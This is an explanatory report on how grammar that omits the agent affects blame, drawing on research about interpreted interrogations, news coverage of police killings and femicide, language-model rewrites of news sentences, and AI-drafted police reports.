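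Telling interpreters to add "by accident" isn't a simple solution, because interpreters in legal settings learn not to add words the speaker didn't use, even though the Spanish grammar carries that meaning here. The opposite problem arises when an English speaker says "I dropped her," because an interpreter working into Spanish may have to choose between an accidental and a deliberate form without knowing which is right. Filipović argues that the officer should ask which is right instead of leaving the interpreter to decide. This would require police and interpreters to agree beforehand on when an interpreter may stop the interview to explain a problem.

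### What an AI interpreter would have to preserve

An AI system that translates *se me cayó* has to choose from the same imperfect English sentences as a human interpreter.

| English version | Is the speaker's role clear? | Is it clearly an accident? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| She fell. | No | No | It omits that he was holding her. |
| I dropped her. | Yes | No | He may have done it on purpose. |
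| I dropped her by accident. | Yes | Yes | It may look like an addition by the interpreter. |
| She slipped out of my arms. | Yes | Almost | The Spanish doesn't mention his arms. |
| She fell on me. | No | Almost | It sounds as if she landed on him. |

The last version follows an English pattern that resembles the Spanish one, as in "The glass broke on me." But this pattern is rare, and none of the English speakers in Filipović's 2013 experiment used it to describe an accident.

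"I dropped her" may be the riskiest wording for an AI system to choose, because it is fluent and most bilingual reviewers would accept it. It would also score well on an automatic comparison with a human translation that used the same wording. A high score for general accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a system preserves this distinction.

A useful test would start with pairs of Spanish sentences that differ only in whether the act was deliberate, such as *botó la botella* ("she threw the bottle") and *se le cayó la botella* ("she accidentally dropped the bottle"). English readers who hadn't seen the Spanish would judge from the translations whether each act was intentional. If they gave the same answer for both sentences in a pair, the translation system would have lost the distinction. The test should also include sentences such as *El vaso se rompió* ("the glass broke"), because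 adding "by accident" to the translation could introduce an excuse the speaker didn't give.

Translating sentences one at a time wouldn't be enough, because the most damaging error in the California case came in a follow-up question. "Where did you drop her?" doesn't contain enough information for a system to choose the right Spanish verb. A system that keeps track of the conversation can reuse the man's own verb and translate the question as *¿Dónde se le cayó?* It could also alert the officer that the man's Spanish indicates an accident, which would give the officer a reason to ask about intent.

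Police who use such a system should keep the original words alongside the translation. The California transcripts of interpreted interrogations were in both Spanish and English, so Filipović could compare what the man said with what the officer heard. The British transcripts were in English only and sometimes left out as much as 20 minutes of conversation, so checking them required the recordings. If a translation omitted that an event was an accident, an AI system that summarized the interview from the English transcript alone could not recover that information.

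## Television news of police killings

Most people learn about police killings from the news, and reporters often learn about them from the police. A reporter can write "An officer killed a man" or "A man died in an officer-involved shooting." *Officer-Involved* (Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues, 2025) measured how often American television news used wording that obscures the shooter, and tested in an experiment how such wording affects readers. Readers were less likely to hold the officer responsible when the shooter was omitted, but a passive sentence that mentioned the officer made no significant difference.

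### The "exonerative tense"

In 2021, Los Angeles police killed a 14-year-old girl, Valentina Orellana-Peralta, who was in a dressing room behind the man they were confronting. The department tweeted that "an OIS occurred," police shorthand for "officer-involved shooting," and that "one of the officer's rounds penetrated a wall." In the second quotation, the bullet is the agent, as the ladder is in "The ladder broke the window," and the officer is mentioned only as the bullet's owner.

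Critics call this kind of writing the "exonerative tense." Moreno-Medina and colleagues credit the phrase to the journalist Radley Balko, who wrote about the grammar of police shootings in 2014, but a similar term is older. According to Language Log's *Mistakes were made* (2009), the columnist William Safire endorsed the political commentator William Schneider's term "past exonerative" in 1991. Schneider was mocking politicians who say "mistakes were made," as Ronald Reagan did about the Iran-Contra scandal in 1987. Zimmer (2007), in a message to a linguists' mailing list, quotes a *New York Times* article in which Schneider says Washington had given the language a new tense.

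None of these constructions is a tense, and they leave out different things. "Mistakes were made" at least implies that somebody made them, while "An OIS occurred" omits who fired and whether the bullet hit anyone. The label also presupposes that the wording exonerates people, a claim about readers that needs testing.

### How software labeled 470,000 sentences

Moreno-Medina and colleagues searched the closed captions of news from more than 900 US television stations, aired from 2013 to 2019, for stories about people listed in two databases, one of killings by police and one of gun deaths in general. A story had to air within a week of the death and include either the victim's name or the address of the shooting. This left about 193,000 stories on 5,759 killings by police and 7,943 by civilians, with 466,636 sentences that described the killing.

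The researchers used software because there were too many sentences to label by hand. One program identified which words referred to the same person, so that "him," "the man" and the victim's name were all treated as one person. The researchers then replaced every reference to the victim with "Pete" and every reference to a civilian suspect with "Adam," because the next program had been trained on sentences containing human names. That program performed *semantic role labeling*, which identifies who did what to whom. In "Adam shot Pete," it labels Adam as the agent of "shot" and Pete as the person affected.

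Simple rules then sorted the sentences. "Pete was killed" counted as passive, and also as agentless if the sentence didn't mention the officer or suspect. "Pete died" and "Pete was pronounced dead" counted as intransitive, and phrases such as "officer-involved shooting" and "the shooting of Pete" counted as nominalizations. Moreno-Medina and colleagues call any of these "obfuscation", though the software couldn't detect whether a writer meant to hide anything.

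These rules catch sentences such as "the man died," but the broad measure also includes "a man was killed by a police officer." Under the published rules, it would apparently also include "Police shot the man, who died in the hospital," because of the word "died." The researchers also report a narrower measure of agent omission, which leaves out passives that name the officer. This measure is more relevant to blame, but it has the same problem with "died."

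### The choice of comparison

Reporters use obscuring sentences for all sorts of deaths, so a count of these sentences means little on its own. Moreno-Medina and colleagues therefore compared coverage of killings by police with coverage of killings by civilians.

The researchers included only civilian killings with an identified suspect, and only stories that named that suspect, so that reporters could have written an active sentence about either kind of killing. After a police shooting, reporters usually know at least that an officer fired. When nobody knows who shot a civilian, "A man was shot last night" is the natural thing to write, so including those cases would have made the comparison unfair.

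This restriction could have biased the sample toward stories that say "Smith shot her." But the results barely changed when the researchers dropped every sentence containing a suspect's name. The results also held up when the researchers removed domestic violence cases, which the restriction had made more common in the sample, and when they gave each victim equal weight. Equal weighting matters because police killings averaged 56 stories each and civilian killings only 19.

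One remaining difference probably makes the gap look too small. A careful reporter has a legal reason to avoid "Smith killed her" before a trial, because a named suspect may turn out to be innocent. The reporter has less reason to avoid "An officer killed him" when the police department has confirmed it.

### How often the news obscured the shooter

Obscuring wording appeared in 35.6 percent of the sentences about police killings and 28.8 percent of those about civilian killings. The data tables show that these are shares of sentences, although the article's introduction describes them as shares of stories.

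| Wording | Killings by police | Killings by civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, with or without an agent | 22% | 17% |
| Agentless passive | 16% | 15% |
| Intransitive verb | 12% | 11% |
| Nominalization | 4% | 3% |
| Any obscuring wording | 36% | 29% |
| Agent omitted (narrower measure) | 27% | 25% |

More than half of the overall gap comes from passives that name the killer, such as "He was killed by police." These make up about 6 percent of sentences about killings by police and 2 percent of those about killings by civilians, calculated by subtracting agentless passives from all passives. The share of sentences that omit the killer differs by only about two percentage points in the raw figures, or three and a half after adjusting for the victim's age, sex and race, the station and the date.

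The gap is wider in the first sentence of a story, which viewers are most likely to notice. In that sentence, obscuring wording was 12 percentage points, or about 40 percent, more common for police killings than for civilian killings. Agent omission was 7 points more common for police killings than for civilian killings, where the rate was 21 percent. This is the best evidence in the news data that television describes the two kinds of killing differently in a way that could affect blame.

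Newspapers showed a similar pattern. In about 49,000 sentences from 166 outlets, agent omission was about four percentage points more common for police killings than for civilian killings after adjustment, a slightly larger gap than on television. On the broad measure, the gap was only about half as large as on television, and it disappeared in first sentences. Nominalizations, however, were more common for civilian killings, perhaps because phrases like "the shooting of" are common in print headlines and opening lines.

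These figures show which wordings journalists used, but not whether any particular sentence misrepresented what the reporter knew. After a gunfight involving several people, "He died in a shootout with police" may be the most anyone can honestly write.

### Four accounts of one killing

To test whether the wording matters, the researchers recruited 2,402 US adults online in March 2022. Each read one of four versions of a short news story, based on a real case, in which an officer responds to a report of domestic violence and a man dies. The versions, which are in the appendix to *Officer-Involved* (2025), differ in the headline and in one later sentence.

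| Version | Headline | Later sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Active | A police officer killed a 52-year-old man | The police officer shot the man. |
| Passive with a named agent | A 52-year-old man was killed by a police officer | The man was shot by police officers. |
| Agentless passive | A 52-year-old man was killed in an officer-involved shooting | The man was shot in an officer-involved shooting. |
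| Intransitive | A 52-year-old man died in an officer-involved shooting | The man got wounded in an officer-involved shooting. |

Participants answered yes or no when asked whether the officer was morally responsible for the death. They also rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the officer should face legal penalties and penalties from the police department.

| Version | Officer morally responsible | Departmental penalties | Legal penalties |
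|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 72% | 3.93 | 3.73 |
| Passive with a named agent | 70% | 3.93 | 3.76 |
| Agentless passive | 66% | 3.65 | 3.42 |
| Intransitive | 61% | 3.66 | 3.47 |

In the last two versions combined, omitting the agent lowered the share of people who held the officer morally responsible by 9 percentage points, a relative fall of 13 percent. Average ratings of support fell by 7 percent for departmental penalties and 8 percent for legal penalties, each a drop of a little under 0.3 points on the seven-point scale.

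These effects are much smaller than those in the restaurant fire story. The effect on penalties has a Cohen's *d* of about 0.13, roughly a quarter of the effect on what Mrs. Smith had to pay. This isn't surprising, since many Americans already have firm opinions about police shootings and few have any about restaurant fires. The police experiment was far larger than the original fire studies, so its estimates are more precise.

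The napkin and Super Bowl experiments didn't test passives, but Moreno-Medina and colleagues tested a passive that names the officer. It made no significant difference to any of the three judgments, although they had expected it to soften them by moving the officer to a less noticeable place in the sentence. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum had suggested a reason to doubt this theory in a comment on Language Log, which is that a passive can give the agent extra stress by putting it at the end, as in "These particular mistakes were made by your own staff."

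The null result doesn't prove that the passive has no effect, since the data for moral responsibility are compatible with anything from a drop of about 8 points to a rise of about 4. Still, "avoid the passive" would be a poor summary of this experiment. A reporter who changes "was killed by an officer" to "died in an officer-involved shooting" removes a passive but makes the officer's role less clear.

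### "Officer-involved shooting"

Both versions that omit the agent use the phrase "officer-involved shooting" twice. The researchers had good reason, since someone who read only "A man was killed" might not have realized that the story was about the police. But the phrase may have its own effect, perhaps because it sounds official or leaves open the possibility that someone else fired, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of omitting the agent.

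Conklin (2022), in *Officer-Involved Shootings*, separately studied how the phrase "officer-involved shooting" affects people's views of whether police behavior was justified. Conklin argues that such language helps officers escape accountability to the public and the media, and calls it "passive language." The phrase is a nominalization, though, and can appear in an active sentence, such as one from the television data about an officer-involved shooting that "claimed the life of a Monroe man."

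A follow-up experiment could separate the two explanations by adding a version such as "An officer killed a man in an officer-involved shooting." That sentence is clumsy, but it names the agent and keeps the phrase "officer-involved shooting." If readers judged the officer as harshly as in the active version, leaving out the agent would be the likelier cause of the effect.

### When the man was reportedly armed

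Half of the participants read that the man "was reportedly armed," and the other half read nothing about a weapon. This detail lowered the share who held the officer morally responsible by 9 percentage points, as much as omitting the agent did. But it lowered the average penalty ratings by 0.75 and 0.83, nearly three times as much as omitting the agent did.

Moreno-Medina and colleagues predicted that wording would matter less when the man was reportedly armed, because some readers would then consider the shooting justified no matter how the story described it.

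| Effect of omitting the agent | No weapon mentioned | Reportedly armed |
|---|---|---|
| Officer morally responsible | −12 points | −7 points |
| Departmental penalties | −0.40 | −0.23 |
| Legal penalties | −0.40 | −0.26 |

The difference between the two columns is in the predicted direction but isn't statistically significant. For moral responsibility, it is 5 points, with a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way. The effects on penalties are clearly significant in the left column but not in the right, at the usual threshold. This doesn't show that wording matters only when there is no weapon, because a result can cross the threshold in one group and miss it in another even when the true effects are the same.

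The researchers point out that all 15 of the effects they compared were larger when the story mentioned no weapon. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the same people contributed to many of those effects. The abstract also describes the effect as stronger in "cases involving unarmed victims," although the stories that mentioned no weapon never said that the man was unarmed.

Television news used obscuring wording more often for police killings than for civilian killings. The gap was 13 points when the person killed by police had no reported weapon and 6 points when one was reported. For agent omission, the gaps were 6 and 3 points. The gap was also larger when body-camera footage existed and when the person wasn't fleeing.

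Moreno-Medina and colleagues suggest that someone may be strategically choosing obscure wording in the cases most likely to provoke criticism of the police. That is possible, but the group without a reported weapon includes cases in which nobody knew whether the person was armed. If the facts of these cases were generally less clear, reporters may have been vaguer for that reason.

### What readers remembered and repeated

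Participants also summarized the story in their own words, which helps show whether the wording hid the officer's role from them or only changed how they reacted to it. Two research assistants classified the summaries from half of the participants without knowing which version each person had read. They agreed on 85 percent, and the team reclassified the rest.

| Version read | Stated that police shot or killed the man | Used the active voice | Omitted the agent |
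|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 92% | 73% | 7% |
| Passive with a named agent | 91% | 59% | 9% |
| Agentless passive | 90% | 46% | 19% |
| Intransitive | 76% | 38% | 29% |

Almost as many readers of the agentless passive version as of the active version said that police had shot or killed the man. But the share who held the officer responsible was 6 points lower, and support for penalties also fell. If only 2 percent more readers missed who fired, they can't explain a 6-point drop, even if all of them changed their answer. So the wording probably also affected readers who knew who had done it. The estimates aren't precise enough to be sure, because the real increase in readers who missed who fired could be several points larger.

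The intransitive version seems to have reduced blame partly by leaving some people unaware that police shot the man. Compared with the active version, the share who stated that police shot or killed him was 16 points lower, and the share who held the officer responsible was 11 points lower. Missing information could explain the whole 11-point drop only if almost none of the people who missed the officer's role held the officer responsible. Both explanations are probably partly right.

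The summaries are an imperfect test of what people knew. Someone who writes "A man died in an officer-involved shooting" may understand that the officer fired and just be repeating the phrase, so some of the apparent loss of information may be copying. The first and last columns also add up to more than 100 percent in two rows, so the categories overlap, presumably because some people named the shooter in one part of the summary and omitted the shooter in another.

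Readers tended to copy the wording they had read. Nearly three quarters of those who read the active version used the active voice in their summaries, compared with 38 percent of those who read the intransitive version. Readers of the intransitive version were also about four times as likely to omit the agent. They wrote their summaries only minutes after reading, so the experiment doesn't show that the effect lasts. But people often share news that quickly, and the next person may get a version that doesn't mention the shooter.

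### Views about policing in general

The effects on broader attitudes were small. Participants could divide a possible $100 donation between a group that supports police reform and one that supports officers' health and safety. Readers of the active version gave about $67 to the reform group. Omitting the agent reduced this by about $3, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

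Omitting the agent also lowered people's estimates of how many people US police kill each year, from about 1,350 to about 1,220. The true number is a little over 1,000, so the omission happened to make their estimates more accurate.

Moreno-Medina and colleagues also looked for an effect outside the experiment. In 2014, 2016 and 2018, the Cooperative Election Study, a large national survey, asked Americans whether their states should spend more or less on law enforcement. The researchers compared the answers of people whose local television had covered a police killing on the day they took the survey or the day before. People whose local news had used more obscuring wording were slightly more supportive of police funding. Wording in the week after the survey, which couldn't have influenced the answers, was not significantly related to them.

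The relationship is tiny. Going from coverage that never omitted the agent to coverage that always did would correspond to an increase in support of about 0.05 on a five-point scale. The article describes a 10-point increase in the share of obscuring sentences as raising support by 9.5 percent, but the regression figures imply an increase closer to 0.1 percent. Another sentence in the article reverses the direction of the finding, apparently by mistake. The 2022 working paper by Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues reports more support after more obscuring coverage, which matches the direction of the regression figures.

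Wording may not explain even the tiny relationship. The researchers didn't know whether the people surveyed had watched the news, and they acknowledge that the killings themselves may have differed. A confusing shootout might lead to both vaguer coverage and more sympathy for the police. The experiment is much better evidence because everyone in it read about the same event.

### From police statements to the evening news

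Television stations didn't use obscure wording more often in Republican areas, which suggests they weren't choosing it to please conservative viewers. If anything, the gap in obscure wording between police and civilian killings was larger in Democratic areas. The gap also didn't depend much on a station's political leaning, whether the conservative company Sinclair owned it, or whether it was local or national. Moreno-Medina and colleagues therefore looked at a source that all of these stations share, the police.

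Many police departments publish a statement after an officer fires a gun. Six of the 25 largest departments had posted usable statements online: Los Angeles, Houston, Philadelphia, Dallas, San Francisco and Louisville. The researchers matched these to television coverage of 60 killings and scored the statements with the same software.

Television coverage omitted the shooter more often when the police statement did. The share of television sentences that omitted the shooter, which averaged 30 percent, was 22 percentage points higher when the statement never mentioned the shooter than when it always did. The difference was 27 points for stations in the same media market as the police department and 18 points for stations elsewhere. One would expect this gap if journalists were copying the statements, because local reporters probably rely more on the local police.

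The researchers compared killings by the same department, so the result can't be due simply to some cities having both vague police and vague reporters. But the circumstances of each killing could still explain it. If three officers and a suspect all fired in a dark parking lot, the police and the reporters might independently write that a man "died in a shootout." This is hard to rule out with only 60 killings, and the researchers call the evidence "not definitive." A more direct test would find reporters who had seen video of the shooting before the police released a statement and check whether their wording changed afterward.

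If journalists do copy the wording, a single statement can affect many stories. The 60 killings produced 1,366 television stories, about 23 per killing, and an AI system that drafted reports for many departments could influence far more.

Police statements can also shape coverage through the facts they include. *Adding Insult to Injury* (2022) examined officials' first statements about 2016 deaths in which on-duty officers used force against people who posed no threat when they were killed. Officials frequently obscured the use of force or claimed the person had been a danger to the officers. A reporter could rewrite such a statement as "An officer shot a man who was threatening him," which makes clear who fired but still repeats a false claim.

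## Femicide reports rewritten by language models

A language model can rewrite a news report to make it clearer who was responsible. *Responsibility Perspective Transfer for Italian Femicide News* (Minnema, Lai and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Italian reports of femicide, the killing of women because they are women. The model whose rewrites put the most responsibility on the killer kept the least of the original content, and another model invented a murder. The project drew on decades of research into how reports of violence against women describe the attacker, and that research has had mixed results.

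### Passive voice in reports of rape

*Syntax, Semantics, and Sexual Violence* (Henley, Miller and Beazley, 1995) found that US newspaper stories usually used "raped" and "murdered" in the passive voice. *Writing about rape* (Bohner, 2001) gives their figures as 70 percent for "raped" and 76 percent for "murdered," compared with 56 percent for "robbed" and 40 percent for "touched." Reporters may be drawing attention away from attackers, but as in coverage of shootings, they may not know who the attacker was or may have a legal reason not to name him. A follow-up study by Henley and colleagues suggested that the pattern could also be explained by how unpleasant the verbs are.

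*Double standards in sentence structure* compared accounts of domestic violence committed by men and by women. Writers used the passive more often when the perpetrator was a man, so the unpleasantness of the subject is unlikely to fully explain why they use it.

Henley and colleagues gave 54 college students mock news reports of rape, battery, robbery and murder to see whether the passive voice affects readers. When reports of violence against women were in the passive, men thought the victim had suffered less harm and the perpetrator was less responsible. Women's ratings didn't change in this way, although both sexes became more accepting of violence against women.

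Later experiments had mixed results. Bohner reports that Lamb and Keon found no difference between active and passive reports. Bohner's own 1998 experiment found an effect only among people who accepted "rape myths," beliefs that excuse rapists or blame their victims. These readers held the attacker less responsible in the passive version if the story contained details that fit the myths, and more responsible if it didn't.

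The much larger experiment on police killings found that using a passive sentence that named the officer had no significant effect. The simplest way to reconcile these results is to give the small studies little weight, because an effect that appears only in men, or only in people with certain beliefs, could easily be a fluke in a sample of 54. The topic may also matter. A passive sentence makes the victim the subject, which may do more harm when some readers are already inclined to blame her.

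A somewhat larger Italian study, *Responsibility attribution in gender-based domestic violence* (Meluzzi, Pinelli and colleagues, 2021), suggests that the effect is real. In it, 274 people read a news report in which only the description of the violence varied. Passives and nominalizations could each lower the perpetrator's perceived responsibility.

### Writers who blamed the victim

In Bohner's 2001 experiment, 67 students at a German university watched a silent film clip of a rape and described it in writing. They used the passive for 23 percent of the attacker's actions during the rape and 14 percent of his other actions. Both figures are high for German, in which about 7 percent of verbs are passive.

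Some of the students saw a clip from the American film *The Accused*, in which the woman dances and seems to flirt with the man before the attack. In this group, students who accepted more rape myths tended to use more passives to describe the attack, with a modest correlation of 0.35. The correlation was close to zero among students who saw two strangers attack a woman walking home, but the difference between the two correlations wasn't statistically significant.

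The students also wrote headlines, whose wording was more strongly related to their opinions. The 20 who used the verb "to rape" rated the woman's responsibility at 1.3 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. The 47 who used the noun "rape" or avoided the word rated it at 2.6. Ratings didn't differ detectably between active and passive headlines, but 20 headlines are too few to rule out a difference.

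This is another reason not to look only for passives. But it doesn't show that nominalizations cause blame, because the students had formed an opinion of the events before they wrote. Bohner also combined the two clips in this comparison. Students who saw the flirting held the woman more responsible, so part of the gap between headlines may have come from which clip the students saw.

Wording can also affect how much readers blame the victim by making her the agent. *Survivors as Agents* (Bonagura, 2024) reports two experiments in which a total of 1,238 people read sentences that presented either the survivors or the perpetrators of assault as agents. When the survivors were the agents, readers held them more responsible and found the perpetrators more likable. The woman is the agent in "She let him into the apartment", but only the grammatical subject in "She was attacked".

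*Reimagining Data Work* (2026) describes workshops in which participants labeled news articles about femicide. Their list of good practices includes using active sentences such as "he killed his wife" and portraying the victim as having agency, as in "her fist is clenched." That one phrase probably wouldn't make readers blame her more. But Bonagura's results suggest that they might if a writer or language model followed the second practice by making her the subject of most of the verbs.

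### Ratings of 400 real sentences

In *Dead or Murdered?*, Minnema, Gemelli and colleagues (2022) studied sentences published by journalists. They used software to search 2,734 Italian news articles on femicide for sentences that described the event in different ways, such as a killing, a death or a tragedy. Then 240 people, mostly university students, rated 400 of these sentences from 0 to 5.

Each person answered one of three questions. The first was whether the sentence focused on the killer, the victim, an object such as a gun, or an emotion such as jealousy. The second was what the sentence presented as the cause of the death, and the third was whom or what it accused. Ratings of focus varied greatly with the wording.

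| Type of wording | Example | Focus on the killer | Focus on the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing, active | He killed her | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Killing, passive | She was killed | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Killing, no verb | The murder | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Death, intransitive | She died | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Catastrophe, no verb | The tragedy | 1.3 | 2.7 |

Active sentences about killing scored about twice as high for focus on the killer as passive ones. Passive sentences scored almost the same as sentences like "She died." The passive score covers both sentences that name the killer and sentences that omit him, so it can't be compared directly with the police experiment. The sentences also differed in content, not only grammar. For example, a journalist who writes "he killed her" may have a confession to report and may describe it in the rest of the sentence.

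The question about blame asked raters whom the sentence accused, not whom they themselves blamed, which limits every result based on it. A reader can see that "A tragic incident occurred in Rome" accuses nobody and still think the killer is entirely to blame. On average, the sentences scored 2.4 for accusing the killer, 1.4 for accusing no one and 0.5 for accusing the victim, so the raters rarely saw open victim-blaming.

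Minnema and colleagues then trained models to predict the ratings. The best was a small Italian version of BERT, a language model often used to classify text. It explained 61 percent of the variation in how strongly a sentence seemed to accuse the killer, but only 24 percent of the variation in how strongly it seemed to accuse the victim.

A much simpler model that only counted words explained 49 percent of the variation in scores for the killer, while one that instead used labels for the type of event and each participant's role explained 30 percent. Words such as *uccide* ("kills") and *moglie* ("wife") raised the predicted score, while *accaduto* ("happened") lowered it. Vocabulary and grammar overlap here, since *uccide* is an active verb, but the result suggests that changing a sentence from passive to active is only one way to change how accusatory it seems.

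### Seven attempts to rewrite the news

In the 2023 project, the models' task was to rewrite a sentence so that the killer seemed more responsible but the facts stayed the same. For example, "Woman murdered by husband" would become "Man murders wife."

A model would ideally learn this from many pairs of sentences that state the same facts in both ways, but newspapers don't publish such pairs. The researchers instead paired sentences about the same case, one with a low blame score and one with a high score. Using each sentence only once gave them 304 pairs, though the two sentences in a pair often contained different details.

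Three of the seven systems used mBART, a model designed for translation. The researchers trained one copy to make the killer seem more responsible and another to make the killer seem less responsible. Each copy learned from the other's output, so the training didn't need matched pairs. Two of the three systems also received details of the case, including the names, the weapon and the relationship between the victim and the killer.

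The other four used GPT-3 with different prompts. The simplest was an instruction in Italian to rewrite the sentence and concentrate on the culprit, and another added ten pairs of sentences as examples. For the last two, the researchers asked GPT-3 to explain how the sentences in each pair differed, because they had discovered by accident that it gave a good definition of the task. Two of the researchers adapted this definition into prompts, chose the best of the resulting rewrites and used them as examples in the final prompts.

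Four people from the researchers' personal networks rated the rewrites of 50 sentences. They scored how responsible the killer seemed and how well each rewrite preserved the original content, both out of 10.

| System | Killer's responsibility | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| mBART | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| mBART, case details after the sentence | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| mBART, case details before the sentence | 4.5 | 3.6 |
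| GPT-3, simple instruction | 2.8 | 6.5 |
| GPT-3, ten examples | 2.1 | 8.2 |
| GPT-3, selected examples, first set | 3.6 | 8.0 |
| GPT-3, selected examples, second set | 3.8 | 6.6 |

The rewrites that scored highest for responsibility scored lowest for similarity to the original, and vice versa. A system can easily score high on similarity by barely changing a sentence. The first set of selected examples gave the best compromise between the two, but the killer's responsibility still averaged only 3.6 out of 10.

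These ratings don't show how much the rewriting helped, because the four raters didn't score the original sentences for responsibility. The evidence of improvement comes from the prediction model developed in 2022, which scored the originals about half a standard deviation below average for blaming the killer. All seven sets of rewrites scored higher, from 0.38 below average to 0.28 above. None scored as high as the high-blame sentences written by journalists, which were 0.45 above average.

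This is a reasonable way to screen the systems, but weak evidence about readers. The prediction model gives higher scores to sentences with words like *uccide*, so a rewrite could score well by adding them without changing anyone's opinion of the killer. Minnema and colleagues describe their survey as a pilot and planned larger ones.

### An invented murder

One of the original sentences quoted someone asking, "How do you want us to feel, when there have been two deaths?" The man in this case had stabbed his former partner to death and then killed himself.

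GPT-3 was given only the quotation, which mentions two deaths but no killer. Its rewrite kept the question but blamed the deaths on "a man who has first killed his ex-wife and then his new partner." This story was plausible, but the new partner's murder never happened. The rewrite also attributed the false accusation to the real person being quoted.

The version of mBART that received the case details first had the opposite problem. Its output described the man killing his wife with a knife and included both their names and ages. Minnema and colleagues considered this factually correct, but nothing remained of the speaker's question.

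Smaller additions are harder to notice. Another original headline reported that a woman had been found dead at home and that her partner was a suspect. GPT-3 added that he was the "principal suspect," and mBART added his name and that he had been arrested. Another article confirms the arrest, but an editor who saw only the headline and the rewrite couldn't have known it was true.

Some models also added opinions, such as that the perpetrator "does not have the right to live." Such a sentence would probably score high for blaming the killer, which is one reason not to treat a higher score as an improvement in itself. Minnema and colleagues say that journalists could use such systems to see other perspectives on an event, but that the systems shouldn't be used to dictate how anyone writes.

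GPT-3 and mBART are very old models, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. Better models should invent fewer murders, but they will still receive sentences that don't identify who was responsible. A model asked to emphasize the killer in "there have been two deaths" needs the rest of the story or the option to leave the sentence unchanged.

A summary can also leave out an agent whom the article names. Suppose an article says that a woman was found dead at home and that her husband confessed. "Woman found dead at home" and "Man confesses to killing wife" are both accurate summaries, and a model could produce the first because the article opens that way.

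The Minnema studies can't show how much such a choice would affect blame. Measuring that would require an experiment in which some people read the full article, others read one of the two summaries, and everyone says how much they blame the husband. The researchers would also need to ask participants whether they knew about the confession, to separate the effect of the wording from that of the missing fact.

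### When readers know that a machine wrote it

Readers may react differently to a sentence if they know that an AI system wrote it. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) tested this with 647 US adults, who each imagined receiving an email from someone called Alex. Depending on the scenario, Alex was thanking a friend, applying for a job as a nanny or data analyst, or giving a colleague feedback.

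ChatGPT had written all the emails, but participants received different information about them. They then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and intelligence. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations from the overall mean.

| Information about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| None | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it without AI | 0.39 |
| Alex may or may not have used AI | 0.13 |
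| AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

People who received no information judged Alex about as favorably as those who believed Alex had written every word. They apparently didn't consider that the email might be AI-generated, although 46 percent of participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. Even an explicit reminder of this possibility had only a small effect. Zhu and Molnar calculate that, if people's impressions reflect how likely they think each possibility is, those who got the reminder put the chance of AI authorship at about 19 percent.

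A later report by Molnar for the University of Michigan supports the main finding. It describes two experiments with more than 1,300 people, most of whom didn't consider that a personal message might be AI-generated. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) also found an "AI penalty" for messages written either with some help from AI or entirely by AI.

The penalty may be smaller for news summaries and official reports. In PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages*, Molnar says that AI-written apologies seem hollow and that using AI for something so personal can feel like a betrayal. But few people expect a crime report to express its author's feelings. Hiding the use of AI could also be worse than disclosing it. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) describes research in which people who compared the two directly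 preferred open use of AI to secret use.

Moral arguments are closer to judgments of blame than thank-you notes are. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), which has a coauthor at Google DeepMind, collected answers to 60 scenarios from people and from two GPT-3.5 models. Some scenarios were trivial, and others were moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five. Another 230 people read the answers, guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with the decision and the reasoning.

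They guessed correctly 64 percent of the time when the set included answers from the older model and 71 percent when it included answers from the newer one. In the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, they agreed more with the AI's answers than with people's, though this preference was statistically significant only for the newer model. Overall, they agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, regardless of who had actually written them.

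Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI, but the participants chose the labels themselves. Disliking an answer may have led someone to guess that a machine had written it. Zhu and Molnar avoided this problem by assigning the information at random. The moral study also asked about the author of every answer, so it can't show whether people would have wondered about AI on their own.

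Neither study measured blame for an event, but together they suggest that most readers of an unlabeled AI-written report will assume a person chose the words. They may then take "Woman found dead at home" as a hint the reporter didn't yet know who killed her, when a model had left out the husband's confession.

Labeling a report as AI-written might weaken readers' assumption that the writer chose the wording for a reason, or it might only make them trust the report less. An experiment could test this by telling all participants who did it, then giving them a report that says either "he killed her" or "she died," with or without the label. If the label reduced the effect of the wording, readers had probably been reasoning about the writer's choice. If the effect stayed the same, the label wouldn't protect readers from the wording.

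## AI-drafted police reports and the grammar AI models prefer

An AI-drafted police report goes out under an officer's name, so most readers will assume that the officer chose the words. Such a report is often the only official record of an incident, as Ferguson (2025) notes in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*. Nearly all criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, so a report can settle a case without anyone testing it at trial. Researchers have measured the grammar that AI models tend to use in general writing and the quality of AI-assisted police reports, but apparently nobody has published a count of how often those reports leave out who acted.

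### Half the passives, twice the nominalizations

The most useful measurements of AI grammar come from *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024), later published in the journal PNAS. The researchers collected 12,000 English texts by people, including news stories, fiction, academic articles, blogs and scripts, and took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. Six AI models were given the first passage and wrote 500 more words in the same style. The researchers compared each continuation with the human author's second passage, using software that counts 66 features of grammar and vocabulary from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber.

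OpenAI's GPT-4o used agentless passives about half as often as people did, but it used nominalizations about twice as often.

| Construction | GPT-4o's rate compared with people's | Does it leave out the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Agentless passive ("the window was broken") | About half | Yes |
| Nominalization ("the destruction of the window") | 2.1 times | Sometimes |
| Present participial clause ("Dana turned, breaking the window") | 5.3 times | Usually not |
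| Intransitive ("the window broke") | Not on Biber's list | Yes |

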